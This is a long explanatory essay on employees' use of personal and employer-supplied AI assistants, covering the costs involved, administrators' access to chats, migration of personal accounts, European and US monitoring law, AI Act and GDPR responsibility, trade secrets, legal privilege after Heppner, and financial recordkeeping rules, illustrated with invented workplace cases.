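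Cost is another objection. Canadian HR Reporter's *Should it be banned?* (2026) cites a Capgemini report in which 59% of organisations had spent more than they expected on AI, and says that Uber capped spending at $1,500 per employee after using up its coding budget. Part of that money pays for private use. In a survey of 2,000 professionals in the US and Canada by Emburse, which sells expense-management software, 61% admitted to using employer-funded AI tools personally, and 18% had used them to apply for jobs. These figures include anyone who had ever done so, so private use could still take up only about a tenth of the time on company plans.

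An approved assistant can also reveal sensitive information inside the firm. One Australian manager described AI-generated analysis that revealed what colleagues earned without breaking any access rule, because the assistant had combined information the employee using it was already allowed to see. Moving Hanneke's question from her Plus account to the company's workspace would keep the prices under the firm's contract, but it wouldn't settle whether she should see all forty clients' prices together.

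### Permitting or paying for personal accounts

Many of the Australian operators let staff open public assistants on company devices and rely on training and judgement to keep sensitive material out. This costs little, and it lets managers see what people use and talk to them about it. Alex Miltsov, a sociologist at Bishop's University in Quebec, says in Canadian HR Reporter that workers often don't know whether they may ask company tools a quick personal question, and that employers should write the rules together with the people who use the tools.

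The weakness of this permission is that employees must judge what is "harmless", and the Australian managers said that many didn't realise what counted as sensitive. Some managers were relaxed about leaks that contained no customer data, although an engineering drawing of a water plant can be sensitive without containing any. Hanneke might reasonably think that a price without a client's name is harmless, but if she asks ten such questions in one account with a memory, anyone who gets into the account could work out whose prices they are. This kind of permission is safer with examples from the firm's own work than with a general instruction to be careful.

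Fewer people publicly defend paying for employees' own subscriptions, but doing so has advantages for a small firm. The employee gets a strong assistant the same day, can choose one she already knows, and doesn't have to spend her own money to keep up with colleagues. The Australian interviews suggest that some employers see individual subscriptions as a stopgap, since one manager planned to "get rid of people's subscriptions" when Copilot arrived.

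The objection to reimbursement is that it gives the employer almost no control, because the account remains personal. Microsoft's rule is an exception. If the design studio paid for an employee's Microsoft 365 Premium, her use of Copilot on the studio's documents would stay under the studio's controls, provided the studio kept them in a business account. The studio would have no such control over anything she pasted into a ChatGPT Plus account it paid for.

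### What happens after employers supply a tool

If approved assistants replace personal accounts, use of personal accounts should fall after a firm introduces one, and by more than at similar firms that don't. Such evidence is hard to find, and the closest is from interviews by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues. Their interviewees thought that approved tools reduced the risk but that people used unapproved ones as well. In several organisations, people were already using ChatGPT when the policy or official tool arrived, and they kept using it. These are managers' recollections, and none of the managers counted users before and after.

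The share of AI users with personal accounts at Netskope's customers fell from 78% to 47% in a year, but that can't show that a policy caused the change, partly because the percentage can fall without anyone changing behaviour. Suppose a firm has 100 AI users, 78 of whom have a personal account. It buys an assistant, and 66 colleagues who had never used AI start using only that assistant. The share with personal accounts is now 78 out of 166, or 47%, although all 78 still have theirs. Netskope's customers did gain many new users that year, and the number of people on personal accounts rose.

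Even a real fall in personal account use on company devices has several possible causes. A block may have led people to use their phones instead, which would look like success in the network data. OpenAI may have moved accounts with a work address into the employer's workspace. The company tool may have improved. Many firms were also buying assistants for reasons unconnected with shadow AI. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, found that use of ChatGPT Enterprise grew rapidly up to March 2026, both because more firms adopted it and because existing customers used it more. A firm that bought licences, blocked personal accounts and trained its staff in the same year can't tell from the fall alone which of the three caused it.

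A comparison with other firms would help. In this invented example, both groups start at the same level, and staff report their use on all devices, including their own phones.

| Share of AI users who do work on a personal account | Before | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that supplied an assistant | 70% | 45% | −25 points |
| Similar firms that did not | 70% | 60% | −10 points |

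The policy would then account for about 15 points of the fall, rather than 25, if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. That is a big assumption, because firms that buy an assistant are often already paying attention to the problem. A large employer could avoid relying on it by giving the assistant to randomly chosen departments first and surveying everyone anonymously. The rollout would take longer, but many firms introduce such tools a few departments at a time anyway.

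## What happens to private conversations in an employer's account?

About a tenth of the time people spend on company plans seems to go on personal matters, so an employer that supplies an assistant also holds its employees' private questions. Hanneke's pumpkin recipe is stored in her firm's ChatGPT workspace on the same terms as her client letters, and a question about a lump in her neck or a loan she can't repay would be too.

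### What administrators can read

According to OpenAI, administrators of a managed ChatGPT account may be able to access, export, audit, keep and delete whatever a member types, uploads or receives. They may also see when and on which device the member signed in. The employer decides whether to share this material with OpenAI for training.

On the Enterprise plan, administrators see usage statistics, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) describe an export that breaks these down by user. The text of the chats is available through the Compliance Platform, which passes conversation logs to the employer's security, archiving or legal-search software. Only a workspace owner can create credentials for the platform's sensitive permissions. A manager who isn't an owner therefore can't browse an employee's chats, but an owner could read them.

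Since 20 October 2026, members of Enterprise workspaces have been able to "lock" a chat. A locked chat does not appear in their history or search, and opening it takes a four-digit PIN or the device's login check. This protects against a colleague who borrows the laptop, but the messages still appear in the compliance logs, and OpenAI states that the PIN does not prevent authorised access there. The word "lock" could easily lead an employee to think that the chats she least wants her employer to read are safe once locked.

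Administrators' access to chats on the Business plan is less clear. OpenAI's *Managing data sharing and privacy in ChatGPT Business* explains that each user has their own chat history and chooses what to share. But ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded that on 28 May 2026 OpenAI removed the statement that "only end users can view their conversations" from its privacy page for business customers. The new text allows administrators to view, export and delete them. The page covers both Business and Enterprise, so people on either plan should assume their employer can read their chats.

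The other providers offer similar access. Anthropic's *Who owns and manages the data of my team?* states that the main owner of a Claude Team or Enterprise account can request exports that may contain members' conversations. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* describes how Enterprise customers can also connect monitoring software to chats, files, projects and sessions with Claude's agents. *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that Microsoft's compliance software, Purview, audits every Copilot interaction and copies prompts and answers into a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, where compliance staff can search them. Google's archive tool, Vault, lets authorised administrators search and export Gemini conversations on work accounts.

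OpenAI says Enterprise owners can limit how long chats are kept, but the limit must be at least 90 days. If Hanneke deletes a chat herself, any copy already saved in her firm's archive will stay there.

### A private account with a company address

The hardest case is chats that someone never meant to put in an employer's account. Suppose Tomas, a planner at Hanneke's firm, opened a free ChatGPT account in 2023 with his work email address. He has used it for production schedules, but also to ask about his knee operation, his overdraft, his separation from his wife and a job at a competitor. In December 2026 the firm, which has the Enterprise plan, proves to OpenAI that it owns the domain in his address.

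1. **The firm verifies the domain.** Tomas can go on using his account, because the firm has not yet added him to its workspace. The firm may already know that the account exists. Bai (2023), in *OpenAI enables transfer of control of non-European accounts to their employer*, described OpenAI's plan to notify organisations of accounts opened with their addresses, and OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) now also allows it to share this information.
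2. **The firm adds Tomas.** It can invite him, synchronise its staff list with ChatGPT or use the setting that adds people when they sign in with a company address. With that setting on, he could join the workspace by opening ChatGPT one evening to ask about his knee.
3. **Seven days begin.** Tomas can use his personal workspace until the deadline, but he can't open the company's until he has dealt with the old one. Administrators can neither extend the period nor switch off the requirement. OpenAI introduced the seven days on 23 October 2026 to give people time to prepare.
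4. **Tomas saves a copy.** OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Enterprise?* advises people who want an export to request, download and check it first, because members can't export their own data from an Enterprise workspace.
5. **Tomas chooses.** He can merge the personal workspace into the company's, which copies most of its content there and puts it under the firm's policies. He can instead export his data and deactivate the personal workspace. A merge is permanent.

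If he does nothing, he apparently loses the use of both workspaces until he chooses. Someone with work to finish will be tempted to merge, because that keeps three years of production schedules where he needs them, but it would also bring in the chats about his separation. The personal workspace stays open during the week, so he could delete the private chats, and any files and memories saved from them, and then merge the rest. That takes an evening, and he would first have to know that the firm can read what he merges.

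The outcome depends on details that Tomas probably didn't think about when he signed up.

| If | Then |
|---|---|
| He had signed up with a private email address | He can keep both workspaces |
| The firm had not verified a domain | The requirement and the deadline don't apply |
| The firm had the Business plan | Its administrators can't make him merge or delete anything |
| The firm's workspace stores its data in a chosen region | He can export and delete his chats but not merge them |

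The first and last rows come from OpenAI's *Getting started with identity and provisioning in ChatGPT Enterprise*. On the Business plan, a member can join a workspace without merging their own into it, but may still choose to merge. OpenAI warns in *Managing workspace lifecycle and migration in ChatGPT Business* that anyone who merges and later leaves the firm loses access to the merged chats too. Members can't export them from the workspace beforehand.

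Anthropic gives people more time but treats those who miss the deadline more harshly. Anthropic's *Claim and migrate accounts on your domain* describes how an Enterprise customer can claim every personal Claude account on its domain. Everyone then has 30 days to bring their chats into the company's workspace or start afresh. At the deadline, Anthropic closes the remaining personal accounts and deletes their data. It emails a download link to those who haven't chosen, but the link works only if they can still sign in. Before claiming the accounts, administrators can see each one's plan, when it was opened and when it was last used. The firm could therefore learn, without reading any chats, that someone pays for Claude Max and last used it on a Sunday. Customers on the Team plan can block new personal accounts but can't claim existing ones.

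### Why a chat reveals more than an email

Employers have been able to read work email for decades, and most employees have learned to be careful with it. People write an email with its recipient in mind, but they often use an assistant to think aloud. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) lists health concerns, legal worries and emotional support among common uses. An assistant also asks follow-up questions, so someone who mentions feeling tired can end up describing a page of symptoms within a few replies.

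An employer might learn from an employee's chats that she is considering leaving, and what pay rise would keep her, six months before she resigns. This is a realistic example, since some of the professionals in Emburse's survey had used tools their employer paid for to apply for jobs. Chats can also contain other people's secrets. Tomas's wife, for example, never agreed to have their separation discussed in his employer's workspace.

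There is little evidence so far that employers misuse these conversations. Illingworth wrote in September 2026 that no employer had been shown to have disciplined someone for the contents of their chats with a company assistant. But an employee who missed a promotion because of a chat would be unlikely to find out, so the lack of known cases is weak reassurance.

### The European test

The leading European ruling on workplace monitoring concerns an employee who sent private messages from a work chat account. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Bucharest, opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company prohibited personal use of its equipment. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for about a week. When he said he had used the account only for work, the company produced a 45-page transcript of messages to his fiancée and his brother, some of them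 intimate. A few came from a separate personal account. The company dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held by 11 votes to 6 that Romania had failed to protect Bărbulescu's private life and correspondence. The European Convention on Human Rights binds states, so the ruling was against Romania and not the company, but national courts have to take it into account when an employee sues. The court wrote that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero", so banning private use of an assistant does not by itself give a firm the right to read everything in it.

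The court listed what national judges should examine. The table applies its list to two invented searches of a ChatGPT workspace.

| Question | After a price list leaks, the firm reads one employee's chats | Every month, the firm searches all chats for signs that people may leave |
|---|---|---|
| Did staff know beforehand? | Yes, the policy explains when the firm reads chats | Only that it "may monitor" use |
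| How far did it go? | One week, two readers | Everyone, with no end date |
| Was there a good reason? | A suspected leak | Curiosity about staff turnover |
| Would something milder have worked? | The firm checked its file logs first | An anonymous survey |
| What were the consequences? | Action only if the chats show a leak | Managers pass people over for promotion |
| Were there safeguards? | A second person approves each search | None |

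The first search would probably be upheld, but the second almost certainly would not. The court also required stronger reasons for reading the content of messages than for monitoring their flow. A report of how often each person uses ChatGPT is therefore easier to justify than a search of what they typed, though both still need justification.

Labelling a chat as private may help protect it from an employer, at least in France. French courts let an employer open files on a work computer unless the employee has clearly identified them as private. In *Libert v. France* (2018), a railway employee had named a drive "personal data", and the European Court of Human Rights accepted the French courts' view that this was not clear enough. By that reasoning, a chat titled "Private: knee operation" might be better protected than a locked chat with no such title. I know of no ruling that applies this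 rule to AI assistants.

### Data protection rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart add duties that apply before anyone reads a chat. An employer needs a specific purpose and a legal basis for collecting personal data, must tell staff what it collects, and faces stricter conditions for health information. Regulators rarely accept an employee's consent as the legal basis, because few people feel free to refuse their employer. Tomas's merge is therefore awkward for the firm too, because it would acquire details of his operation and his marriage that it has no use for, and his click in a migration window is a weak justification for keeping them.

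The GDPR also gives employees a right to a copy of their personal data. Someone who has merged a private workspace and can't export it can still ask the employer to provide or erase the chats.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office's October 2023 guidance on monitoring workers tells employers to choose the least intrusive method that achieves their purpose, and to assess the effects in advance if the monitoring is likely to put people at high risk. Opinion 2/2017, from the EU's data protection authorities, is older but more specific about mixed use. It recommends preventing misuse over detecting it, and giving employees private spaces, such as calendar entries marked "private", that the employer opens only in exceptional circumstances. Company assistants seldom have such a space, though a locked chat can look like one.

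Regulators enforce these rules. In December 2024 the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined a property company €40,000 for monitoring employees excessively, including with software that measured inactivity and took regular screenshots of their computers.

### Works councils

In several European countries, employers must involve employees' representatives before monitoring starts. A German works council has a right of co-determination over technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A managed assistant with exportable logs very probably qualifies, so the employer needs an agreement with the works council or a decision from a conciliation board. Dutch works councils have a similar right of consent, while French ones must be consulted but can't veto the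 monitoring.

A Hamburg labour court reached the opposite result for personal accounts in January 2024. An employer had let staff use ChatGPT for work through accounts they opened and paid for themselves, and its works council tried to stop this. The court refused, partly because the employer had no access to the accounts and so could not use them to monitor staff. The employer therefore did not have to negotiate with the works council, but the same lack of access leaves a firm unable to retrieve its documents.

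### The United States

American employees have much less protection. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts intercepting messages and accessing stored ones, but it has exceptions for consent and for access authorised by the service provider. Employers usually get consent through a policy that staff accept when they start. In *Smyth v. Pillsbury* (1996), a federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed the claim of a manager fired over his emails, even though he said the company had promised to keep email confidential.

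Some states go further. New York has required private employers since 2022 to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring, and Connecticut and Delaware also require notice. In California, employees of larger businesses can ask what personal information their employer holds. These laws mostly require employers to disclose monitoring and do not require it to be proportionate, which is the core of the European test.

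The type of account can still matter. In *Stengart v. Loving Care* (2010), New Jersey's highest court protected emails that an employee exchanged with her lawyer on a company laptop through her personal, password-protected Yahoo account. She would have had a much weaker case if she had written from her work address.

### Rules that protect both sides

Employers have good reasons to keep access to these conversations. They may need to trace a leak, investigate a harassment complaint or recover the work of someone who has left. They can't exempt every chat an employee marks as private, because someone copying the client list could use that label too. But once a manager has read about an employee's diagnosis, the employee can't undo the disclosure. The conflict is sharpest when one chat contains both a client's budget and a family problem, because a search for the budget will also turn up the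 family problem.

Firms can avoid much of this conflict, however. A firm can use software to scan chats for client data and have a person read a chat only after an alert. It can require two people to approve each search, keep line managers out of the process and record who opened which chats. It can also delete chats after 90 days unless it needs particular ones for an investigation or the law requires it to keep them longer. A short retention period means losing some useful history, so it suits a workspace for drafting better than one where staff record decisions.

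A firm can also give people like Tomas far more than seven days. The period starts when the firm adds them to the workspace, so the firm can announce the change a month earlier and explain how to save or delete private chats. OpenAI advises administrators to check for existing personal accounts and review the automatic setting before adding people. If that setting stays on, the seven days may start before the firm has announced the change.

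OpenAI recommends a personal account for anything people want to keep outside their organisation's control. Employees can follow that advice at work only if the firm hasn't blocked personal accounts on its laptops. A firm that needs to block them could offer a guest wireless network for private phones, as Opinion 2/2017 suggests, and tell staff that the company assistant is the wrong place to ask medical questions.

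## Who is legally responsible when work is done on a personal account?

In Europe, an employer usually stays responsible for the work its staff do on their own AI accounts. Under the two most relevant EU laws, the AI Act and the GDPR, responsibility depends much more on what the assistant was used for than on who owns the account. An employee's letter to her landlord is therefore still private use when she writes it in the company's workspace, although the employer takes on some duties by storing it.

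### Two exemptions for private life

The AI Act places most of its duties on providers, which develop an AI system or market it under their own name. It places some on deployers, which use a system "under their authority". Article 3(4) excludes use in a "personal non-professional activity" from the definition of a deployer, and Article 2(10) exempts individuals from deployers' duties when the activity is "purely personal" (Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the current text).

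The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat an activity as professional if someone regularly gains money from it, or if it belongs to a business, trade, occupation or freelance job. Someone who has ChatGPT describe one old bicycle for sale is acting privately. Someone who lets an agent look for customers for a side business, a use OpenAI recommends, is a deployer. "Purely" means that the person must be acting in a personal and non-professional capacity, so a request that serves both their job and their private life doesn't qualify as private. The guidelines don't bind courts, and the Commission wrote them for the AI Act's transparency rules, but the definition of a deployer is the same throughout the Act.

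The GDPR has a similar exemption in Article 2(2)(c) for an individual's "purely personal or household activity". Under the regulation's preamble, that activity must have no connection to a professional or commercial activity. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) has read the exemption narrowly in two cases about people who were not at work.

In 1998 Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in the Swedish parish of Alseda, made web pages at home about herself and 18 colleagues, including their hobbies, some phone numbers and one colleague's injury, according to the CJEU's press release. The court held in 2003 that the exemption covers only activities "in the course of private or family life", as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. It did not cover publishing the details to an indefinite number of people.

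František Ryneš put a camera on his house after vandals broke his windows, and it also filmed the street. In *František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014), the CJEU decided that this filming was "directed outwards from the private setting" and therefore not exempt from EU data protection law. Private letters and address books remain exempt, according to the legal blog Recent ECL (2014), and a national court must still weigh a householder's interest in protecting his family and property.

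The AI Act and the GDPR sometimes differ on what counts as personal use. The Commission treats a private person who spreads deepfakes on social media as acting personally, so the AI Act's labelling duty does not apply. Under *Lindqvist*, the GDPR would apply to the same post if it showed a real person. The difference rarely matters at work, because neither law's personal-use exemption covers tasks done for an employer, even on a private phone or in an account the employee pays for.

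The GDPR puts the main responsibility on the controller, the party that decides why and how personal data are used. The table applies both laws to three invented cases.

| Case | Deployer (AI Act) | Controller (GDPR) | Main point of dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recruiter ranks applicants in a personal account, against company rules | Probably the employer | The employer | Whether a firm has "authority" over a use it has forbidden |
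| A nurse summarises patients' notes on a private phone | Probably the hospital | The hospital | Whether notes without names are still personal data |
| An employee drafts a private complaint in the company's workspace | Nobody | Nobody for the drafting, the employer for the stored copy | Whether a complaint about work is "purely personal" |

### The recruiter who breaks the rules

A recruiter who uploads 60 CVs to her own ChatGPT Plus account and asks for the ten best is doing her job, even if the firm's policy forbids personal accounts, so neither exemption covers her or the firm.

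One view is that the firm is the deployer whatever its policy says. AI Act Pilot, a compliance-advice site, argues that a company becomes a deployer when three of its staff use an assistant nobody authorised. The Commission's guidelines give this view some support, because they don't require a deployer to have technical control over the system, and they extend a professional deployer's transparency duties to anyone who uses the system on its behalf. The recruiter is ranking applicants on the firm's behalf.

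The opposing view starts from the Commission's definition of authority as taking responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used. A firm that banned the tool decided not to use it. The guidelines also say that employees are not separate deployers when they act under the employer's instructions and control, but this recruiter ignored her instructions. On this view, she could be the deployer herself.

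No court seems to have settled the question. If a written ban on personal accounts were enough to avoid liability, a firm could benefit from the rankings without meeting the legal duties that come with them. Courts therefore have good reason to reject that defence, at least where managers knew or should have known about the use. The firm's case would be much stronger if it had blocked personal accounts on its laptops and had no sign that anyone was getting round the block.

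Responsibility is clearer under the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board, in which the national regulators work together, presumes that an organisation controls the processing its staff do as part of its activities. A firm isn't exempt just because it can't open the account. In a 2018 case about notes that Jehovah's Witnesses took while preaching door to door, the CJEU held that their community was a joint controller with the preachers, even though it had no access to the notes, and that written instructions from the community weren't required. In a 2024 case against the German legal publisher juris, the court held that a company can't avoid paying compensation merely by showing that an employee disobeyed its instructions.

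The firm has no data-processing contract with OpenAI for the recruiter's personal account. It would have to treat the upload as a possible data breach, and report it to the regulator within 72 hours of finding out unless it was unlikely to put the applicants at risk.

### AI literacy, softened in July

Deployers already have a legal duty concerning their staff's understanding of AI. From February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, a sufficient level of "AI literacy". The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this requirement on 27 July 2026 with a duty to take measures that *support* the development of AI literacy. Employers need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Legislators changed the duty because they considered it a particular burden on smaller firms.

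The duty covers staff and others who use AI systems on the organisation's behalf, and it doesn't mention who supplied the system. A small design studio that tells its staff to use their own ChatGPT accounts therefore owes them some guidance, and a firm that merely knows its staff do this probably does too. A page of examples from the firm's own work might be enough for a studio of six people, though not for a hospital. An EU employer that gave its staff no guidance or training, which Deloitte found to be common in the UK, would struggle to show that it had taken any measures.

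### High-risk duties from December 2027

The AI Act classes systems for ranking or filtering job applicants as high-risk. *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), from the lawyers' blog Data Protection Report, explains that human involvement doesn't change this classification, even if a recruiter makes the final choice. It adds that simpler tools, such as one that extracts data from CVs, may escape most of the duties.

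The duties would have applied from August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for recruitment and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Article 26, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* sets out, will then require a deployer to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- appoint competent people to oversee the system;
- monitor how it works and report serious incidents;
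- keep its logs for at least six months, where the logs are under the deployer's control;
- tell applicants that it is using the system to help decide about them.

A firm can't do most of this for an account it doesn't know about. The duty to keep logs may not apply, because the recruiter controls them, so firms with the worst oversight would have to keep the fewest logs.

The firm might even count as the system's provider. Under Article 25(1)(c), a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that the system becomes high-risk. It would then need, among other things, a quality management system, a formal assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements, and an entry in an EU database. According to Data Protection Report's lawyers, ordinary use of an off-the-shelf assistant for a high-risk purpose can be enough. *EU AI Act unpacked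 #22*, from the law firm Freshfields, is more cautious and expects the line between deployer and provider to need case-by-case analysis.

Whether uploading 60 CVs once "modifies" a system's purpose depends partly on its original purpose. In May 2026 the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) proposed that an assistant marketed as good for almost everything is intended for high-risk uses, unless its provider clearly and consistently excludes them. Under the draft, an exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes this as effectively a presumption against such assistants and thinks it may be hard to avoid.

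| If the assistant's provider | Then the assistant is | And the recruiter's firm is probably |
|---|---|---|
| Markets it for everything, including hiring | High-risk already | A deployer |
| Clearly excludes hiring everywhere | Not high-risk until someone uses it that way | Possibly a provider |

A careful exclusion by OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore move the heavier duties onto the firm. The amended Article 25 also releases the original provider from helping the new one with documents and technical access if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A recruiter could not be expected to produce a conformity assessment for ChatGPT, so realistically the use would be unlawful and the firm would have to stop it.

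### The nurse with a private phone

A nurse dictates notes on eight patients into a free assistant on her phone and asks for a handover summary. The phone, account and mobile connection are hers, but the summary is entirely for the hospital, so the hospital is the controller. It is probably the deployer too, particularly if it has no assistant of its own and the ward managers know that staff use personal ones. A self-employed midwife who did the same for her own clients would be both controller and deployer.

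Leaving out the patients' names helps less than she may think, because a rare diagnosis, a ward and a date can together identify someone. In September 2025 the CJEU held, in a case about the EU authority that deals with failing banks, that the same data may be personal for an organisation that can link them to people and not for a recipient that can't. The assistant's provider could use this ruling to argue that the data aren't personal in its hands, but the hospital can't, because it has the records that link them to patients.

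Summarising notes is not a high-risk use by itself. Asking the assistant which emergency department patient to see first comes close to triage, which is on the Act's high-risk list. A nurse could do both within two messages, using the same account and phone and working for the same employer.

The nurse's own legal responsibility depends on whose purposes she serves. If she kept the summaries because one patient was her neighbour and she was curious, she would be a controller for that use and could face a fine or a claim herself. The UK Supreme Court made a similar distinction in 2020, when it held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an auditor who had published the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues. The court found that he had acted out of a grudge and not to further the company's business. The recruiter and the tired nurse were both trying to do their jobs,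 so that defence would be much weaker for their employers.

An employer that has to pay can't always recover the money from the employee. Dutch law, for example, makes employees liable to their employer for damage they cause at work only if they acted with intent or conscious recklessness. The employer is more likely to warn or dismiss the employee, and even that is hard to justify if the rule was unclear or managers ignored it themselves.

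### A private complaint in the company's workspace

An employee uses the company's ChatGPT in her lunch break to draft a complaint to her landlord about damp in her flat, and mentions that the neighbour upstairs has been ill. Because the activity is personal, neither she nor her firm has duties as a deployer under the AI Act, although OpenAI keeps its duties as a provider. The GDPR exempts her letter as private correspondence.

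The exemption protects her but not the firm. The GDPR still applies to organisations that supply the means for private processing, and the firm chose the service, decides how long to keep chats and may be able to export them. Most regulators would therefore treat it as the controller of the stored copy, which now includes information about the neighbour's health. If the firm never wanted this data and has no purpose for it, it has a good reason to delete the chat quickly, but only a weak argument that it has no duties while it keeps the chat. The limits on reading such chats also apply.

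The case is harder if the complaint is about her manager or unpaid overtime. She is acting for herself and against the firm, so it would be strange to call the firm the deployer. But the complaint is about her job, so it may not be "purely personal" under either law, and she might in theory be a controller with duties towards her manager. In practice, European data protection law leaves people plenty of room to pursue legal claims, and she has more reason to worry about who might read the draft. Moving it to a personal account keeps it from the firm's administrators, but it could still be used in a court case.

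### Trade secrets

A firm that wants a court to protect a trade secret must show it took reasonable steps to keep it secret. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive and the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, both from 2016, include this requirement in similar words. Neither law lists the steps, and which steps are reasonable depends on the value of the information and the size of the firm. Courts commonly look for confidentiality agreements, limited access and some effort to enforce the rules.

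When Hanneke put a client's contract, with its 12% discount, into her Plus account, OpenAI got a copy, but the discount did not become generally known, because other packaging firms still didn't know it. Her firm therefore shouldn't lose its trade secret protection over one upload against the rules. It risks losing that protection if it tolerates such uploads. In 2020, a court of appeal in Stuttgart was particularly critical of companies that let staff save files containing trade secrets on private storage devices, and a personal AI account is also a form of private storage.

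Work done on personal accounts may hurt the firm years later in a different dispute. Suppose a salesman takes the client list to a competitor and the firm sues. If the firm paid for staff to have their own Plus subscriptions and let them upload client prices, his lawyer can argue that it never treated the list as a secret. A monitoring log of 400 warnings about uploaded price lists can help show that the firm took care, but if nobody followed up the warnings, it is evidence of carelessness.

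### Privilege and a consumer assistant

In American law, attorney-client privilege lets clients keep confidential conversations with their lawyers out of court, and the work product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan refused both protections to a man who had used the consumer version of Claude.

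Prosecutors had charged Bradley Heppner, a former executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude to write reports on his possible defence, partly from information his lawyers had given him. He later shared the reports with his lawyers. The FBI found about 31 such documents when it searched his home.

Rakoff gave three reasons why privilege did not apply:

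1. Claude is not a lawyer. This alone was enough to decide the matter.
2. The chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect them, train on them and disclose data to third parties, including in disputes and to government authorities.
3. Heppner was not seeking legal advice from his lawyers when he typed, since they had not told him to use Claude, and Claude itself disclaims giving legal advice. Rakoff thought this point closer than the others.

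The reports were not work product either, because Heppner wrote them on his own initiative and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy. Rakoff added in a note that Heppner had also given up any privilege in the information from his lawyers by typing it in.

Only the second reason depends on the account. Rakoff's description of the training was probably too broad, because Anthropic began training on consumer chats by default only in the autumn of 2025, but the right to disclose chats to others would probably have been enough for him anyway. A business contract that promised confidentiality would weaken this reason but not the first, so a managed account would not by itself have changed the result for Heppner. Rakoff suggested that the outcome might differ if a lawyer directed the client to use the tool, since it could then resemble an expert working for the lawyer. The law firm McGuireWoods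 points out that the ruling doesn't address a secure business assistant used at a lawyer's direction.

A federal court in Michigan had reached the opposite result a week before Rakoff published his reasons. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman suing without a lawyer had used ChatGPT to prepare her case, and the court protected that material from the other side as work product. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Warner was doing a lawyer's work for herself, while Heppner had lawyers but acted without them. The federal rules for civil cases also protect material that a party prepares herself, and Rakoff was ruling in a criminal case. And people usually lose work product protection only by letting the material reach an opponent, whereas telling almost any outsider can end attorney-client privilege.

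The disagreement is about whether an assistant is a tool, like a word processor, or someone the user is talking to. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the *Heppner* ruling on the second view. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, object that by Rakoff's reasoning a defendant who needed an AI translator would also lose privilege, and they worry about people who can't afford much of a lawyer's time. The translator is a strong example because nobody would say that a client had confided in it, but it applies less clearly to Heppner, who asked Claude for arguments.

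An employer could lose legal privilege over its lawyer's advice if someone pastes that advice into a personal account to get a shorter version. The company would have an argument that Heppner lacked, because he gave up his own privilege, while a company's privilege belongs to the company, and the US Supreme Court held in 1985 that its management decides whether to waive it. A court might therefore find that the company keeps its privilege when a junior employee pastes the advice. It would be less likely to do so if the managing director pasted it, and in PagerDuty's survey senior leaders were more inclined than other staff to use AI without telling anyone.

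If an employee uses a personal assistant to draft a complaint about her manager and the dispute reaches an American court, her employer could ask for the chats and cite *Heppner* in support. She would do better to ask her lawyer first whether and how to use an assistant.

### Business messages that firms must keep

Financial firms in the US have a stricter duty, because failing to keep a business message can be an offence even if nobody is harmed. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers, which trade securities for clients or themselves, to keep copies of communications about their business, including messages between colleagues, for at least three years. The rule covers business messages on private phones as well as those on the firm's email system.

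The SEC began enforcing its recordkeeping rules heavily in December 2021, when JPMorgan's securities business agreed to pay it $125 million because staff had discussed business over WhatsApp, text messages and personal email. The derivatives regulator fined JPMorgan another $75 million. In September 2022, 16 Wall Street firms agreed to pay the SEC more than $1.1 billion in total for similar failures. Such firms generally had policies against using these channels, but supervisors responsible for enforcing the policies had used the channels too. A ban on personal AI accounts would protect a firm no better if its managers broke it.

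It is less clear whether a chat with an assistant is a "communication" of this kind. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees broker-dealers, reminded its members in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology, but it didn't specify which prompts a firm must keep. If a broker asks ChatGPT on a personal account to shorten a letter and then sends the letter from the firm's email, the broker has sent the client one message, and the firm has a copy. A lawyer could argue that the prompt was only a draft. Another could reply that the broker sent a client's details to an outside company, and that the firm should be able to show what he sent.

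The drafting argument doesn't hold for agents that send messages themselves. If the broker connects a personal agent to his own messaging account and it answers a client's question about a bond, a business message has gone out through a channel the firm doesn't record, even though he didn't type it.
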